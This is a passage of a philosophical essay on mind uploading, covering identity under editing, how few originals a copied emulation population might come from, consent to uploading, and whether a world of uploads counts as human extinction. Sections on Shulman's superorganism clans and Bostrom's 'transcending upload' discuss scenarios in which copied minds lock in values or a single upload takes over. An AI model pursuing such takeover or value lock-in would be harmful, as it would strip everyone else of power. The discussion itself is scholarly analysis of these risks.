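| Share of the original remaining | After 1 edit | After 14 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
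| Edits always replace the same 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Edits fall at random | 95% | 49% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Edits always replace untouched traits | 95% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The calculation gives reason to worry about case 4, the future of heavily edited workers. Each generation recognized the one before it, but that is very little evidence of how much of the scanned people remains. If what matters in survival is direct connection, and that connection comes in degrees, those people may have gradually disappeared without anyone dying on a particular day.

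The last generation could still be human, because the calculation measures distance from one person, not from humanity. If each edit replaced some of the accountant's traits with those of other human beings, version 100 could be as human as anyone alive today while sharing almost nothing with her. Even without editing, a woman of seventy may have kept less than half of the memories and habits she had at ten, and we still consider her human.

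Conversely, an edit to a small percentage of a mind can be a large change. The reward edit might alter far less than 5% of the accountant's mind, counted trait by trait, yet it took away nearly everything she cared about. To judge case 4, we would need to know what the edits changed as well as how many there were.

### Is changing ourselves part of being human?

Transhumanists, who want people to be free to use technology to exceed their biological limits, tend to see chosen edits as a continuation of human development. Chalmers suggests that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines might load their brains into computers and then enhance them there. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that our present way of existing is only a tiny part of what is physically possible, and that the rest may include extremely valuable ways of living and thinking.

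Blackford adds that evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. He quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of human nature if we can do it without endangering the good parts. Violent aggression, for example, is a typical human trait. A population that had edited it out would score slightly lower on the capacities test, but few people would miss it. So a trait being human isn't by itself a reason to keep it.

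The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he defines as improving our abilities far beyond what is currently possible for humans. In *Good Philosophical Advice about Enhancement*, he calls a change "transformative" if it significantly alters how we value our experiences, beliefs or achievements, and argues that some such changes are bad for us even if a smaller change would be good.

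He takes his example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep their memories but acquire alien values, and soon urge everyone else to join them. They would pass a memory test and approve of their own transformation, so the example is a good objection to the view that memory and later approval are enough.

Agar also argues that greater ability can destroy the value of an activity. A chess player with a chip as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second but would miss out on the experience of developing a talent over many years. In a letter to John Danaher, Agar says we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. A mind that no longer shared human concerns might understand every sentence of *Emma* but have no reason to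 read it. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, treats Agar's position as a form of evaluative conservatism, the view that we should give some preference to the values in our current way of life even when enhancement promises other goods.

A review of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* argues that horror at other people's changed values is poor evidence that they have lost their humanity. Romans had similar worries about Christians, as American segregationists did about civil rights campaigners. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* argues that some things might be valuable for us even though we could achieve or fully understand them only after becoming posthuman. Agar objects that we needn't adopt dogs' values just because they have a better sense of smell. Hughes and Bostrom agree that posthumans could be wrong about what is valuable, as we can. Their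 argument gives people today little help in deciding which unfamiliar values to trust.

Agar's argument seems stronger against the edits in case 4 than against enhancement in general. The transhumanist defence of enhancement depends on people choosing changes because they expect better lives, but the edits in case 4 spread because they make better workers. Someone could therefore welcome self-modification and still regard case 4 as a disaster. Agar and the transhumanists would disagree more about a society whose members had freely edited themselves into something we couldn't understand.

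If normal human memory can't sustain a person's identity over a very long life, an emulation might have to edit her mind to remain the same person. Agar doubts that it could do so for two hundred years or more, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience in about ten weeks. The review of his book calls his doubt speculative and suggests that enhancement might strengthen personal memories over long periods.

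## Would a population copied from a few hundred people still be humanity?

An unedited emulation may be as human as the person it came from. But a population of such emulations could still be very unlike humanity if nearly all of them came from the same few people, as in cases 2 and 3.

### Why so few originals

The estimate comes from a post on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson expects most of a population of trillions or more to come from "a few hundred well-known clans". In his book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, describes Hanson as predicting that only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would ever be scanned. His own claim seems weaker, because he also expects social divisions between large clans and small ones. Many other people might therefore be scanned but seldom copied.

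Part of the explanation is that employers prefer the best workers, but size also helps a clan directly. Someone who has worked with hundreds of copies of Maria knows what to expect from the next one, and Hanson thinks emulations would rather deal with familiar types than with strangers, as our foraging ancestors did. A big clan can also advise its members using records of how similar copies fared in the same job. Within each occupation, he expects a few clans to dominate, much as a few brands dominate most kinds of food and sporting goods. But the brand data he cites leave out brands with less than 1% of their market, so we can infer little from them about how many small clans could survive.

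In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines copies of one upload making up a large fraction of all contract lawyers, but grants that a family of such similar minds might do worse in work that needs creativity. He also doubts that any one such family would exceed a third of the population.

The concentration would probably increase with time. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, predicts that the top clans will slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital because engineers will find more useful tweaks, employers will learn which clans suit which jobs, and each clan's capital will drift at random. Random drift would presumably matter even if all clans were equally good, because a clan that had been lucky with its investments could afford more copies.

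### Measuring the loss

The number of clans is a poor measure of variety if some are enormous and others tiny. A better one is the effective number of clans,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is one clan's share of the population. The sum in brackets is the chance that two emulations picked at random come from the same original. Competition regulators use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

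With 300 equal clans, the sum is 300 × (1/300)² = 1/300, so the effective number is 300. If 10 clans instead hold half the population equally and the other 290 split the rest equally, each big clan has 5% and each small one about 0.17%. The sum is then 0.025 + 0.0009 ≈ 0.0259, so the effective number is about 39, although there are still 300 clans.

| Population | Chance that two emulations share an original | Effective number |
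|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal clans | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300 equal clans | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10 clans hold half, 290 share the rest | 2.6% | 39 |
| 10 clans hold 90%, 290 share the rest | 8.1% | 12 |
| 1 clan holds a third, 299 share the rest | 11.3% | 9 |

For people alive today, the figure is close to eight billion, since only identical siblings come from the same fertilized egg, and even they don't share memories.

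The formula treats any two clans as equally different, so 300 graduates of one business school would score the same as 300 people from 300 cultures. It also gives little weight to small clans, which might be the only ones that remember a particular language.

### The comparison with genetics

When a few people found a new population, their descendants inherit only the gene variants those few happened to carry, which geneticists call a founder effect. Around 1775, a typhoon left about twenty survivors on Pingelap, a Pacific atoll. One of them apparently carried a variant that causes total colour blindness, which affects roughly one person in 30,000 elsewhere but up to a tenth of the islanders' descendants. Chance could shape a copied population in a similar way. If the person copied most often was afraid of dogs, and their copies made up a third of the population, that third might be afraid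 of dogs too.

Geneticists also speak of effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. Estimates for our species over the long run are often around 10,000, because our ancestors were few for a long time. One common measure of variety is the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random, differ. In a generation with N breeding people, the share of it that survives is about

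1 − 1/(2N).

A random sample of 300 people would keep, on average, 99.8% of the original population's genetic diversity, measured as heterozygosity, and a sample of 39 would keep 98.7%. Rare variants are more likely to be lost, but by this measure a few hundred founders are plenty.

That result is too reassuring for case 3. Three hundred colonists would have children, each a new mixture of two parents, and after several generations hardly anyone would closely resemble a founder. Copying creates no new mixtures, so even a trillion copies would have only 300 starting points unless emulations merge or raise children, and Hanson expects children to be rare. Genetic diversity also doesn't guarantee diversity of minds. Any one human population contains about 85% of our species' genetic variation, so 300 people from a single town would carry most of the common gene variants but might share one language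 and one religion.

In another way, the comparison is too gloomy. Genes pass on almost unchanged, but copied minds would change with experience, and groups of them would develop their own habits. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of genetic clones, suggests that any clan above a certain size would invent a private language, as some identical twins do. It also predicts that clan members would often disagree about politics and religion, since genes only weakly determine such views. Emulations would disagree less at first, because a copy starts with the original's adult convictions as well as temperament, but after a century apart they might disagree about as much as anyone else.

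### If almost every culture is missing

People speak about 7,000 languages today. If 300 scanned people in case 3 each spoke three languages, with no overlap, they would cover 900, and more than 6,000 languages would have no speaker. In practice, successful professionals would share a handful of languages, so many more would be lost. The emulations could learn some of the lost languages from recordings and grammar books, but none of them would have childhood memories of hearing those languages.

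Temperaments would be better preserved if the originals were a random sample. A trait found in one person in 100 would be missing from 300 random people only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A trait found in one person in 1,000 would be missing about 74% of the time. But the sample wouldn't be random. Hanson's emulations are clever and hard-working, and they also tend to be married, religious and extraverted, because he thinks such people are more productive. Shy people, atheists and night owls would be scarce.

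According to Reason, Hanson believes that up to a thousand originals would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the emulation economy needs. That may be true, but an economy can run well without parts of human culture, such as Basque lullabies.

The best argument that humanity survives such a loss is that small founding populations have always counted as human. Suppose a plague spared only 300 people in one Norwegian valley. Nearly every culture on Earth would be gone, but nobody would deny that the survivors were humanity, even before they became varied again. If emulations can belong to the human lineage at all, being copied from only a few people doesn't exclude them. They still descend from human minds and share a human psychology, which was the most plausible test of descent.

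I think this argument shows that the lineage would continue, but not that the loss is acceptable. The plague would still be the worst disaster in history, both for the deaths and for the end of thousands of ways of living. The valley's inhabitants could at least expect their great-grandchildren to be new kinds of people. In case 2, biological humans would keep many of the missing languages and temperaments alive, even if they had no influence on the economy. This is one of the clearest reasons to prefer case 2 to case 3.

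### Is a billion copies a billion people?

On the branching view of identity, a billion copies of one woman are all her, while on most other views they are a billion people who remember the same childhood. Hanson finds it unclear whether copies lose their common identity gradually or at a definite point as they diverge. We can often decide how to count them without answering that question, because the right count depends on why we are counting.

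If one copy burns her hand, the others feel nothing, and giving a painkiller to a different copy doesn't help her. So anyone trying to relieve suffering should count every conscious copy separately. It is harder to decide how to count a billion copies that start from the same saved state, receive identical inputs and continue to have identical experiences. Some people would say there is one experience running on a lot of hardware, and others that there are a billion experiences. Working copies would stop being identical almost immediately, because each would have a different task.

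Elections are harder to make fair. If every emulation has a vote, a candidate can win by making enough copies of herself before the election. Dividing one vote among all the copies of each scanned person would prevent this, but a billion copies who have lived separately for a century would together have no more say than one person who was never copied. Hanson agrees that one vote per emulation would work badly. He thinks votes weighted by running speed might be feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring.

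A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that it is nonsense to ask how many emulations there are, because a clan is like a piece of software that starts and stops copies as needed, so there are no lasting individuals to count. This is a fair description of copies that last an hour, so a census at noon could give a very different answer from one at midnight. But a definite number of copies would still be running at noon, and each of them might be able to suffer.

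### Clans that act as one

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives a reason to treat some clans as single agents. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some members might agree with Parfit that little is lost when an emulation is deleted if a copy made last night carries on. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it, as a soldier might for her country, because other copies will take up their projects. Even a woman who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to encourage such loyalty. Before she splits into two copies, she cares about both equally, so she would like them to care about each other.

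Shulman also argues that a clan willing to delete its members would have a competitive advantage. It could make the fullest use of fresh, short-lived copies, which he thinks might multiply output several times. It could try different teaching methods on a million copies, keep the best students and delete the rest. It could also limit its own numbers to keep its earnings up, without relying on courts to prevent illegal copying. Where everyone else earns barely enough to run, even a modest advantage would let such a clan outbid its rivals for hardware, so superorganisms could become the majority.

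Such clans are powerful because their values needn't drift. The clan tests one saved version exhaustively, runs copies of it briefly, and replaces them before experience can change their loyalties. Billions of these copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with a separate officer to watch each of the other residents. Shulman points out that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival clans could also use joint teams of inspectors to enforce treaties, and might eventually form a world government that way. This could prevent the ruinous competition that Bostrom fears, but it would also make it easier for a single upload to take over.

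Shulman gives war as an example. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. Self-interested citizens would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might consider the loss no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. If its hardware then doubled every month, it would be back to full size in under four months, since 2^3.33 ≈ 10. This estimate is optimistic because the factories that build the hardware would be targets too. Hanson also expects emulations to fear the destruction of war even if they don't fear death.

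A billion loyal copies might therefore count as one political actor. If all the clans in the second example above were superorganisms, ten agents would control half the population. But a conscious copy who agrees to be deleted is still a person, just as a soldier who would die for her regiment is. A superorganism that deletes a million members a day may be killing a million willing people a day.

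In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale, though teams and firms manage it better than nations. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to combine in one mind. A clan that keeps returning to a single saved version would therefore innovate less, and its all-rounder would lose to specialists at each task. Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

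The point about specialists is convincing and suggests that large clans would split into many branches with somewhat different aims. The point about contracts is weaker, because a copy might change its mind when the time came, and someone would then have to enforce the agreement. Shulman's loyal copies would make good enforcers, but being copies of one person isn't enough to make a clan loyal. A comment on Hanson's post points out that copies who all believe the individual comes first would gain little from sharing that belief. Hanson wrote in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly.

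### Who chose the originals?

If clans can keep their values fixed, it matters a great deal whose values they start with. In Hanson's scenario, the first people scanned are volunteers at the peak of their careers, and investors pay for the scans they expect to be profitable. Nobody picks 300 people to represent humanity. Hanson advises anyone who wants to found a large clan to be very productive when the era begins, or young and very promising. If biological humans make the first selection, as Caplan expects in his Econlib post, the preferences of a few employers in one decade could determine what most people are like from then on.

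Shulman suggests deliberately selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations for benevolence, so that any superorganisms they form have decent values. That seems better than leaving the selection to employers, but it gives enormous power to whoever decides what counts as benevolent, and a government confident enough to decide that for everybody might be untrustworthy.

Choosing people to scan by lottery would be fairer. Of 300 people drawn at random from around the world, about half would be women, about a third would come from China or India, and some would be children, farmers or unemployed. But the lottery would determine only who was scanned. If employers could then choose whom to copy, copies of just ten winners might still make up half the population.

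A limit on copying would protect variety more directly. If no clan may hold more than a share c of the population, the effective number of clans can't fall below 1/c. If Hanson is right in guessing that no clan would exceed a third, that minimum is three. A legal limit of 1% would raise it to 100. The authorities would have to enforce the limit everywhere and set a rule for when a branch had changed enough to count as a new clan. Any clan close to its limit would have a strong incentive to argue that some of its members were no longer the same person.

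## Is it extinction if everyone chooses to be uploaded?

In case 1, everyone on Earth is scanned with their consent, so nobody has to select a few hundred originals. Whether this is an extinction depends on who or what is left afterwards, not on whether people agreed to it. Consent can only affect whether case 1 wrongs anyone, though it also makes the case feel much less like a catastrophe.

Suppose everyone on Earth instead agrees to have no more children. Nobody forces anyone, and people live out comfortable lives. About 120 years later the last of them dies and humanity is extinct, even if nobody did anything wrong. Case 1 likewise ends *Homo sapiens*, however many people sign the form. It may not end the human lineage if emulations count as descendants, but whether they count doesn't depend on consent.

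The childless pact is certainly an extinction, even though it kills nobody. Case 1 leaves eight billion successors, but if the pessimists about scanning are right, the scans kill everyone who is uploaded. People could also abandon the pact some forty years later, when the youngest girls could still have children, but they could not return to their bodies after a destructive scan.

Consent would excuse case 1 only if people knew what they were agreeing to, were free to refuse, and had the authority to decide for anyone else affected.

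### Agreeing to an unknown

Patients often consent to operations that might kill them. A surgeon can tell them that 5% of earlier patients died, which helps them decide whether to take the risk. Nobody could give a figure like that for a destructive scan, because an emulation would report success whether or not the original person had survived. Someone considering the scan could learn every engineering fact about it and still not know whether she would wake up.

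Someone choosing to be uploaded also wouldn't know what life as an emulation was like. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* uses the idea of a transformative experience, which a person can't properly imagine in advance and which may change what she cares about. Someone about to lose a limb can at least learn from people who have lost one, but nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, so there is no one to learn from. Becoming an unedited emulation is a milder case, because an existing emulation could describe how virtual food tastes. Its reports would be useful only to someone who already believed that it could taste anything.

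At most, then, people could consent to a gamble. That doesn't make their consent invalid, since people may knowingly take risks that nobody can measure, but the gamble could still be a bad one.

### Agar's wager

Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that most people should turn down uploading. His *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) presents the choice as a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload, and John Searle, who denies that computers can think. Searle imagines sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers could fool a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word, and he thinks a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either.

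If Kurzweil is right, someone who uploads gets a longer life and a far more powerful mind, while someone who refuses lives on with whatever enhancements leave the brain intact. If Searle is right, the person who refuses still lives, but the person who uploads dies and is replaced by a machine that feels nothing. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil should refuse, because uploading would still carry a 20% chance of death.

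Some arithmetic shows what this requires. Let p be the chance that uploading kills you, S the value of the life you would have if you stayed, and U the value of the uploaded life if you survive. Counting death as zero, uploading is the better bet only if

(1 − p) × U > S, or U/S > 1/(1 − p).

| Chance that uploading kills you | How good the uploaded life must be, compared with staying |
|---|---|
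| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

At 20%, the uploaded life only has to be a quarter better, which seems easy to achieve if uploading brings genius and perfect health. Agar therefore needs to show that the people who refuse would already have nearly everything they want. He expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload, so people who upload could be giving up a thousand healthy years. He also thinks each extra benefit matters less to us than the last. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. A vastly enhanced mind might also stop caring about its children, which most parents would find as chilling as being unable to protect them.

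The last point doesn't apply to the unedited emulations in case 1. The rest is plausible but depends on a guess about which technology comes first.

Even if an emulation is conscious, it might be somebody else. The person scanned takes this risk in addition to the risk that the emulation feels nothing.

### What the critics say

Neil Levy replies in *Searle's wager* that "avoid whatever might kill you" is useless advice because too many ordinary actions might kill us. An American's yearly chance of dying on the road is roughly 1 in 8,000, and people still drive to the cinema. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, traces this objection to a passage in Agar's book suggesting that any probability of death above zero is enough reason not to upload. Levy is right about that version of the wager, but his objection has much less force against a 20% risk, which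 is over a thousand times the yearly risk from driving.

Levy also thinks the probability of death is lower than Agar recognizes. This is harder to accept once we include the question of whether the upload would be the same person, since more than half of the philosophers surveyed about uploading thought it meant death. Agar argues that when intelligent people have honestly reached a different conclusion from yours, you should allow that they may be right.

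In a LessWrong forum discussion of the article, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one commenter considers it confused to ask for the probability that you will "really go on". A follower of Parfit might agree, because if there is no further fact about survival, there is no unknown outcome to assign a probability to. Another reply, which the discussion credits to the writer Gwern, is that someone could steal an upload, copy it millions of times and torture the copies. That would be worse than death, so treating death as the worst outcome makes uploading look safer than it is.

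### People with little to lose

Agar makes an exception for people who are dying. If someone has six months to live and her emulation might last fifty years, the uploaded life would be a hundred times longer, so she could reasonably accept a very high risk that it won't be hers.

The startup Nectome has been trying to recruit such people, although it can offer only to preserve a brain, not to emulate one. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) reports that the company originally planned to put terminally ill clients on life support, anaesthetize them, and pump embalming chemicals through their neck arteries while they were still alive. In MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, a co-founder called the experience "identical to physician-assisted suicide". About 25 people paid $10,000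 deposits to join a waiting list, including Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. MIT ended its contract with the company in April 2018. Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* reports that Nectome's founder later told reporters the depositors were only "early supporters" and had been promised nothing.

In May 2026 the company was planning to move from pigs to people. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) says the plan relies on Oregon's Death With Dignity law, which lets terminally ill adults obtain medication to end their lives. Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminally ill California man is first to undergo cryonic preservation* (2019) describes a precedent in which Norman Hardy, who had terminal prostate cancer, chose an assisted death and the Alcor foundation then preserved him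 cryonically.

A planned death matters because there is little time to preserve the brain once its oxygen runs out. *Nectome all that I know* explains that cells lining the brain's blood vessels swell and block them, and after about 15 minutes fluid can no longer reach most of the brain. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* summarizes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which researchers preserved whole pig brains in fine detail using a method designed for use with assisted death.

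Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, which describes the service as still unavailable, cites a survey of more than 300 American doctors. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a future revival. Someone would still have to revive the client, and the person who woke up would have to be her. If she puts the overall chance at 5%, the later life would need to be worth 20 times what she gives up, which is easy to satisfy if she gives up a few bad weeks.

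A client's consent could still be compromised. Ethicists mentioned by Hoodline worry about combining assisted dying with a commercial service. A client might choose to die months earlier than she otherwise would have, to leave a better-preserved brain. The company also has an incentive to encourage her hopes, and no client will be able to complain if the process fails. In 2018, its co-founder told MIT Technology Review, "Product-market fit is people believing that it works."

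### The price of refusing

Agar's wager is a reason to refuse uploading only as long as people who refuse can still live well. In Hanson's economy they might not be able to, at least if they are biological humans with no savings.

Suppose life without uploading is worth 100, uploaded life is worth 110, and uploading carries a 20% risk of death. Uploading is then worth 0.8 × 110 = 88 on average, so everyone should refuse. But if enough people upload anyway, competition from their copies might reduce the value of staying to 80. Uploading is then the better choice, and the rest follow. Each of them has chosen sensibly but ends up with a gamble worth 88 instead of the safe life worth 100 they had before.

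The pressure can also be social. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, people join once enough others have, and the model applies equally well to uploading. Suppose a village has 100 people. One will upload whatever the others do, another will if one neighbour has, another if two have, and so on up to someone who will upload only when she is the last person left. All 100 sign consent forms and upload, although only one would have done so whatever the others did.

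Such pressure doesn't always make consent invalid. When young people leave a real village and the school closes, they haven't coerced the families who then move too. But the last villagers here can escape hardship only by uploading, which, unlike moving to town, may kill them. Their consent seems valid only if people who refuse can count on an income, a hospital and somewhere to live.

It is unclear who could guarantee this. Agar sees little chance of a stable agreement between people whose powers stay the same and uploads whose powers keep growing. The transhumanist James Hughes, however, thinks democratic societies could protect everyone's rights despite large differences in ability. According to *Weak transhumanism*, Agar also warns that greatly enhanced beings might claim a higher moral status and treat ordinary people as we treat laboratory animals. Unedited emulations would have no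 basis for such a claim, but they could still outvote the people who stayed behind. Any guarantees would therefore have to be in place before most people left.

### Eight billion signatures

Some people can't consent at all. More than 50 million people have dementia, and about two billion are children. Parents can consent to treatment that a sick child needs, but a healthy ten-year-old has most of her life ahead of her and therefore the most to lose if uploading turns out to be a mistake. It would be better to let her decide as an adult, but more children would be born while she grew up. For everyone to be an adult on the day of the scan, as a fully consensual case 1 requires, people would have to agree to have no children for about eighteen years beforehand.

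If the emulations are new people, they haven't consented to being created. Each would remember signing the consent form, but the original person signed it. Ordinary children don't agree to be born, so creating emulations without their consent needn't be a serious wrong if they have good lives. It would be a serious wrong if a software error left them in constant distress and the engineers had known this might happen.

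A majority vote for uploading wouldn't give anyone the authority to scan people who refuse, even though a majority can vote to raise everyone's taxes. If the people who refuse are numerous enough to sustain a population, *Homo sapiens* survives and case 1 doesn't occur.

Surveys suggest that many people would object to uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues asked 952 people across four studies to judge a scientist who uploads himself. In the scenario, tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, 160 and then 221 visitors to a Finnish library, and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations.

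People who cared more about moral purity condemned the scientist more in all four samples, and people familiar with science fiction condemned him less. People more sensitive to sexual disgust also condemned him more in the two studies that measured this sensitivity. These effects are modest. A one-point difference on the seven-point purity scale went with about 0.14 to 0.27 of a point more condemnation. It made no detectable difference whether his mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, or whether his heart stopped.

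Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more approving of uploading, and conclude that people don't regard uploading as dying. But they say that higher scores on their suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. That would reverse the result, so it is safer not to rely on it.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) also asked about the afterlife in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later survey of 1,007 people. Average approval of uploading, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.58 among people who believed death was the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern resembles Agar's wager, since people who expect something good after death have less need to be uploaded. Laakasuo and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because having no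 use for something isn't a reason to condemn it; people with good eyesight, for example, don't disapprove of glasses.

All these averages are close to the midpoint of 4, even though the upload works in the story. Readers didn't have to consider that the scientist might be dead, and they weren't asked to follow him. They would probably approve less of a real procedure that might kill them and that everybody would undergo at once.

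### When everyone makes the same bet

Suppose eight billion people all give valid consent to a 20% risk of dying from uploading. If each person faced a separate risk, as in surgery, about 1.6 billion would die and 6.4 billion would live. That would be horrific, but humanity would go on. But the risk in uploading is shared, so either nearly everyone survives or nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still 1.6 billion, but there is now a one-in-five chance that all eight billion die.

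Each person can consent to a 20% risk of her own death, but the chance that nobody is left depends on how many others sign, which no individual consent form mentions. If everyone uploads and the scans fail, nobody will be left to discover the mistake. If even 1% of people stayed biological, 80 million would remain to carry on the species. They would also be the only people left whose consciousness wasn't in doubt, and they might one day develop a theory good enough to show whether the scans had worked.

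The outcomes that count as a loss also differ between the individual and humanity as a whole. Suppose there is a 20% chance that emulations are conscious but are new people, and a separate 10% chance that they feel nothing. Each person who uploads then faces a 30% chance of death. But someone who cares mainly about whether there are still people who love, argue and make things should worry most about the 10% chance that emulations feel nothing.

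About 60 million people die every year, so over 27 years of delay, as many people would die as are expected to die from the scan. This is a good reason to offer uploading to people who are dying, as Agar's exception allows, but a poor reason to scan healthy people. If everyone could choose a scan near the end of life, and people went on having children, most of the benefit would be available without risking the whole species. Case 1 is hard to defend against that alternative, even if everyone's consent is valid.

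### If nobody has a complaint

Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Torres is sympathetic to the view that only the process can be bad or wrong, so if it harmed nobody, there would be nothing to regret. Others think the absence of people would be a further loss.

Valid consent could remove most objections to the process of uploading everyone, but it can't make up for what is missing afterwards. The same people could just as willingly agree to have no children, and their deaths would leave an empty planet. Uploading might make up for the loss by leaving successors, since a world of happy, conscious emulations would have most of what people usually fear losing through extinction.

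On Finneron-Burns's 2017 argument, only harms to existing people count, so a pact to have no children would wrong nobody if everyone accepted it freely and the last generation were properly cared for. In case 1, an adult who knowingly accepts the risk has given up most of her grounds for complaint, but a child whose parents consented for her has not, and neither has a villager who uploaded because the hospital had closed. On this view, having successors doesn't make the scan more acceptable, though emulations can have complaints of their own once they exist.

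James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), asks why it should matter when humanity ends, given that it will end eventually. He thinks it is hard to find a reason from a timeless, impersonal point of view. In his view, we want extinction to come later for reasons that belong to a particular generation, which has children to care for and plans it wants others to continue. If he is right, the last biological generation's hopes matter a great deal in case 1. People who regard the emulations as themselves or their heirs may have little reason to object, but people who longed for grandchildren do have a reason.

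Lenman also denies that human history has a natural narrative shape, so he rejects the idea that extinction is bad because it cuts the story short. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) defends something close to that idea. Some human projects have a goal that no single generation can reach. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and each generation takes it a little further, so it would be a shame to stop now. Art has no such end point, so it would make little sense to hope that humanity will complete it.

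On this account, consent makes no difference, because a project that everyone has willingly abandoned is still unfinished. Under the childless pact, people would abandon science, while in case 1 they could hand it on. Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying the baton, but adds that they needn't be any particular people. Emulated physicists who remember their training and care about the same problems seem suited to continue the work, even if they are not the people who were scanned. Once the important projects were complete, this reason for going on would disappear for emulations and biological humans alike, whereas the value of happy lives has no such limit.

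Even emulations that felt nothing might print a correct theory of every physical force, but this wouldn't achieve the goal of understanding nature, because nobody would be left to understand it.

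## How do definitions of existential catastrophe classify a future of uploads?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what it could have become. Anyone who defines the term has to decide who belongs to "humanity". Under several of the best-known definitions, every biological human could disappear without an existential catastrophe, while other definitions count the end of *Homo sapiens* as an extinction whatever comes after it.

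### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Uploads come from people on Earth and can think, so a world full of them would still contain Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom treats uploads as possible inhabitants of a good future, so he plainly doesn't use "life" in a strict sense that excludes programs.

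He sorts existential catastrophes into four kinds, and renamed them about a decade later.

| 2002 name | What happens | Nearest class in the later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | Flawed realization |
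| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything we value | Subsequent ruination |

Bostrom uses "posthumanity" to mean a society of highly enhanced beings that we might one day become, with much longer lives and much greater abilities than ours. Under his classification, failing to become posthuman is a catastrophe even if people go on living as they do now.

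One of Bostrom's shrieks is "take-over by a transcending upload". In this scenario, engineers scan somebody before anyone has built human-level AI. The upload improves its own mind, which makes it better at making further improvements. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhumanly intelligent while everybody else stays at roughly a human level. It could then stop others from uploading, and the future would reflect the wishes of that one egoistic upload.

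Bostrom says that a successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness, so by his account the uploaded tyrant has a human mind. Everyone else might still be alive too. The outcome is a catastrophe because one person's preferences have shut out nearly everything else the future could have contained. A repressive world government is a shriek for the same reason, even if all its members are biological humans. If the upload protected everyone's freedom and let others upload too, the definition would give no reason to call the result a shriek.

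In Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, competition among uploads erodes what we value without anyone taking over. His 2004 paper describes the same erosion, but here he distinguishes two ways that "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive things they enjoy, can lose out. If property rights hold, they keep what they own but their share of the total shrinks. If property rights fail, more efficient rivals can take their resources, and the hobbyists die out.

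Even the milder outcome could be a whimper if enough potential were lost. Suppose the hobbyists keep one planet of music and friendship while joyless workers fill a million others. The hobbyists have lost nothing, but the future contains about a millionth of the music it could have. If the workers had been hobbyists too, there would be just as many uploads but no whimper. Software makes runaway improvement and fast competition easier, but Bostrom never counts the move from brain to computer as a loss in itself.

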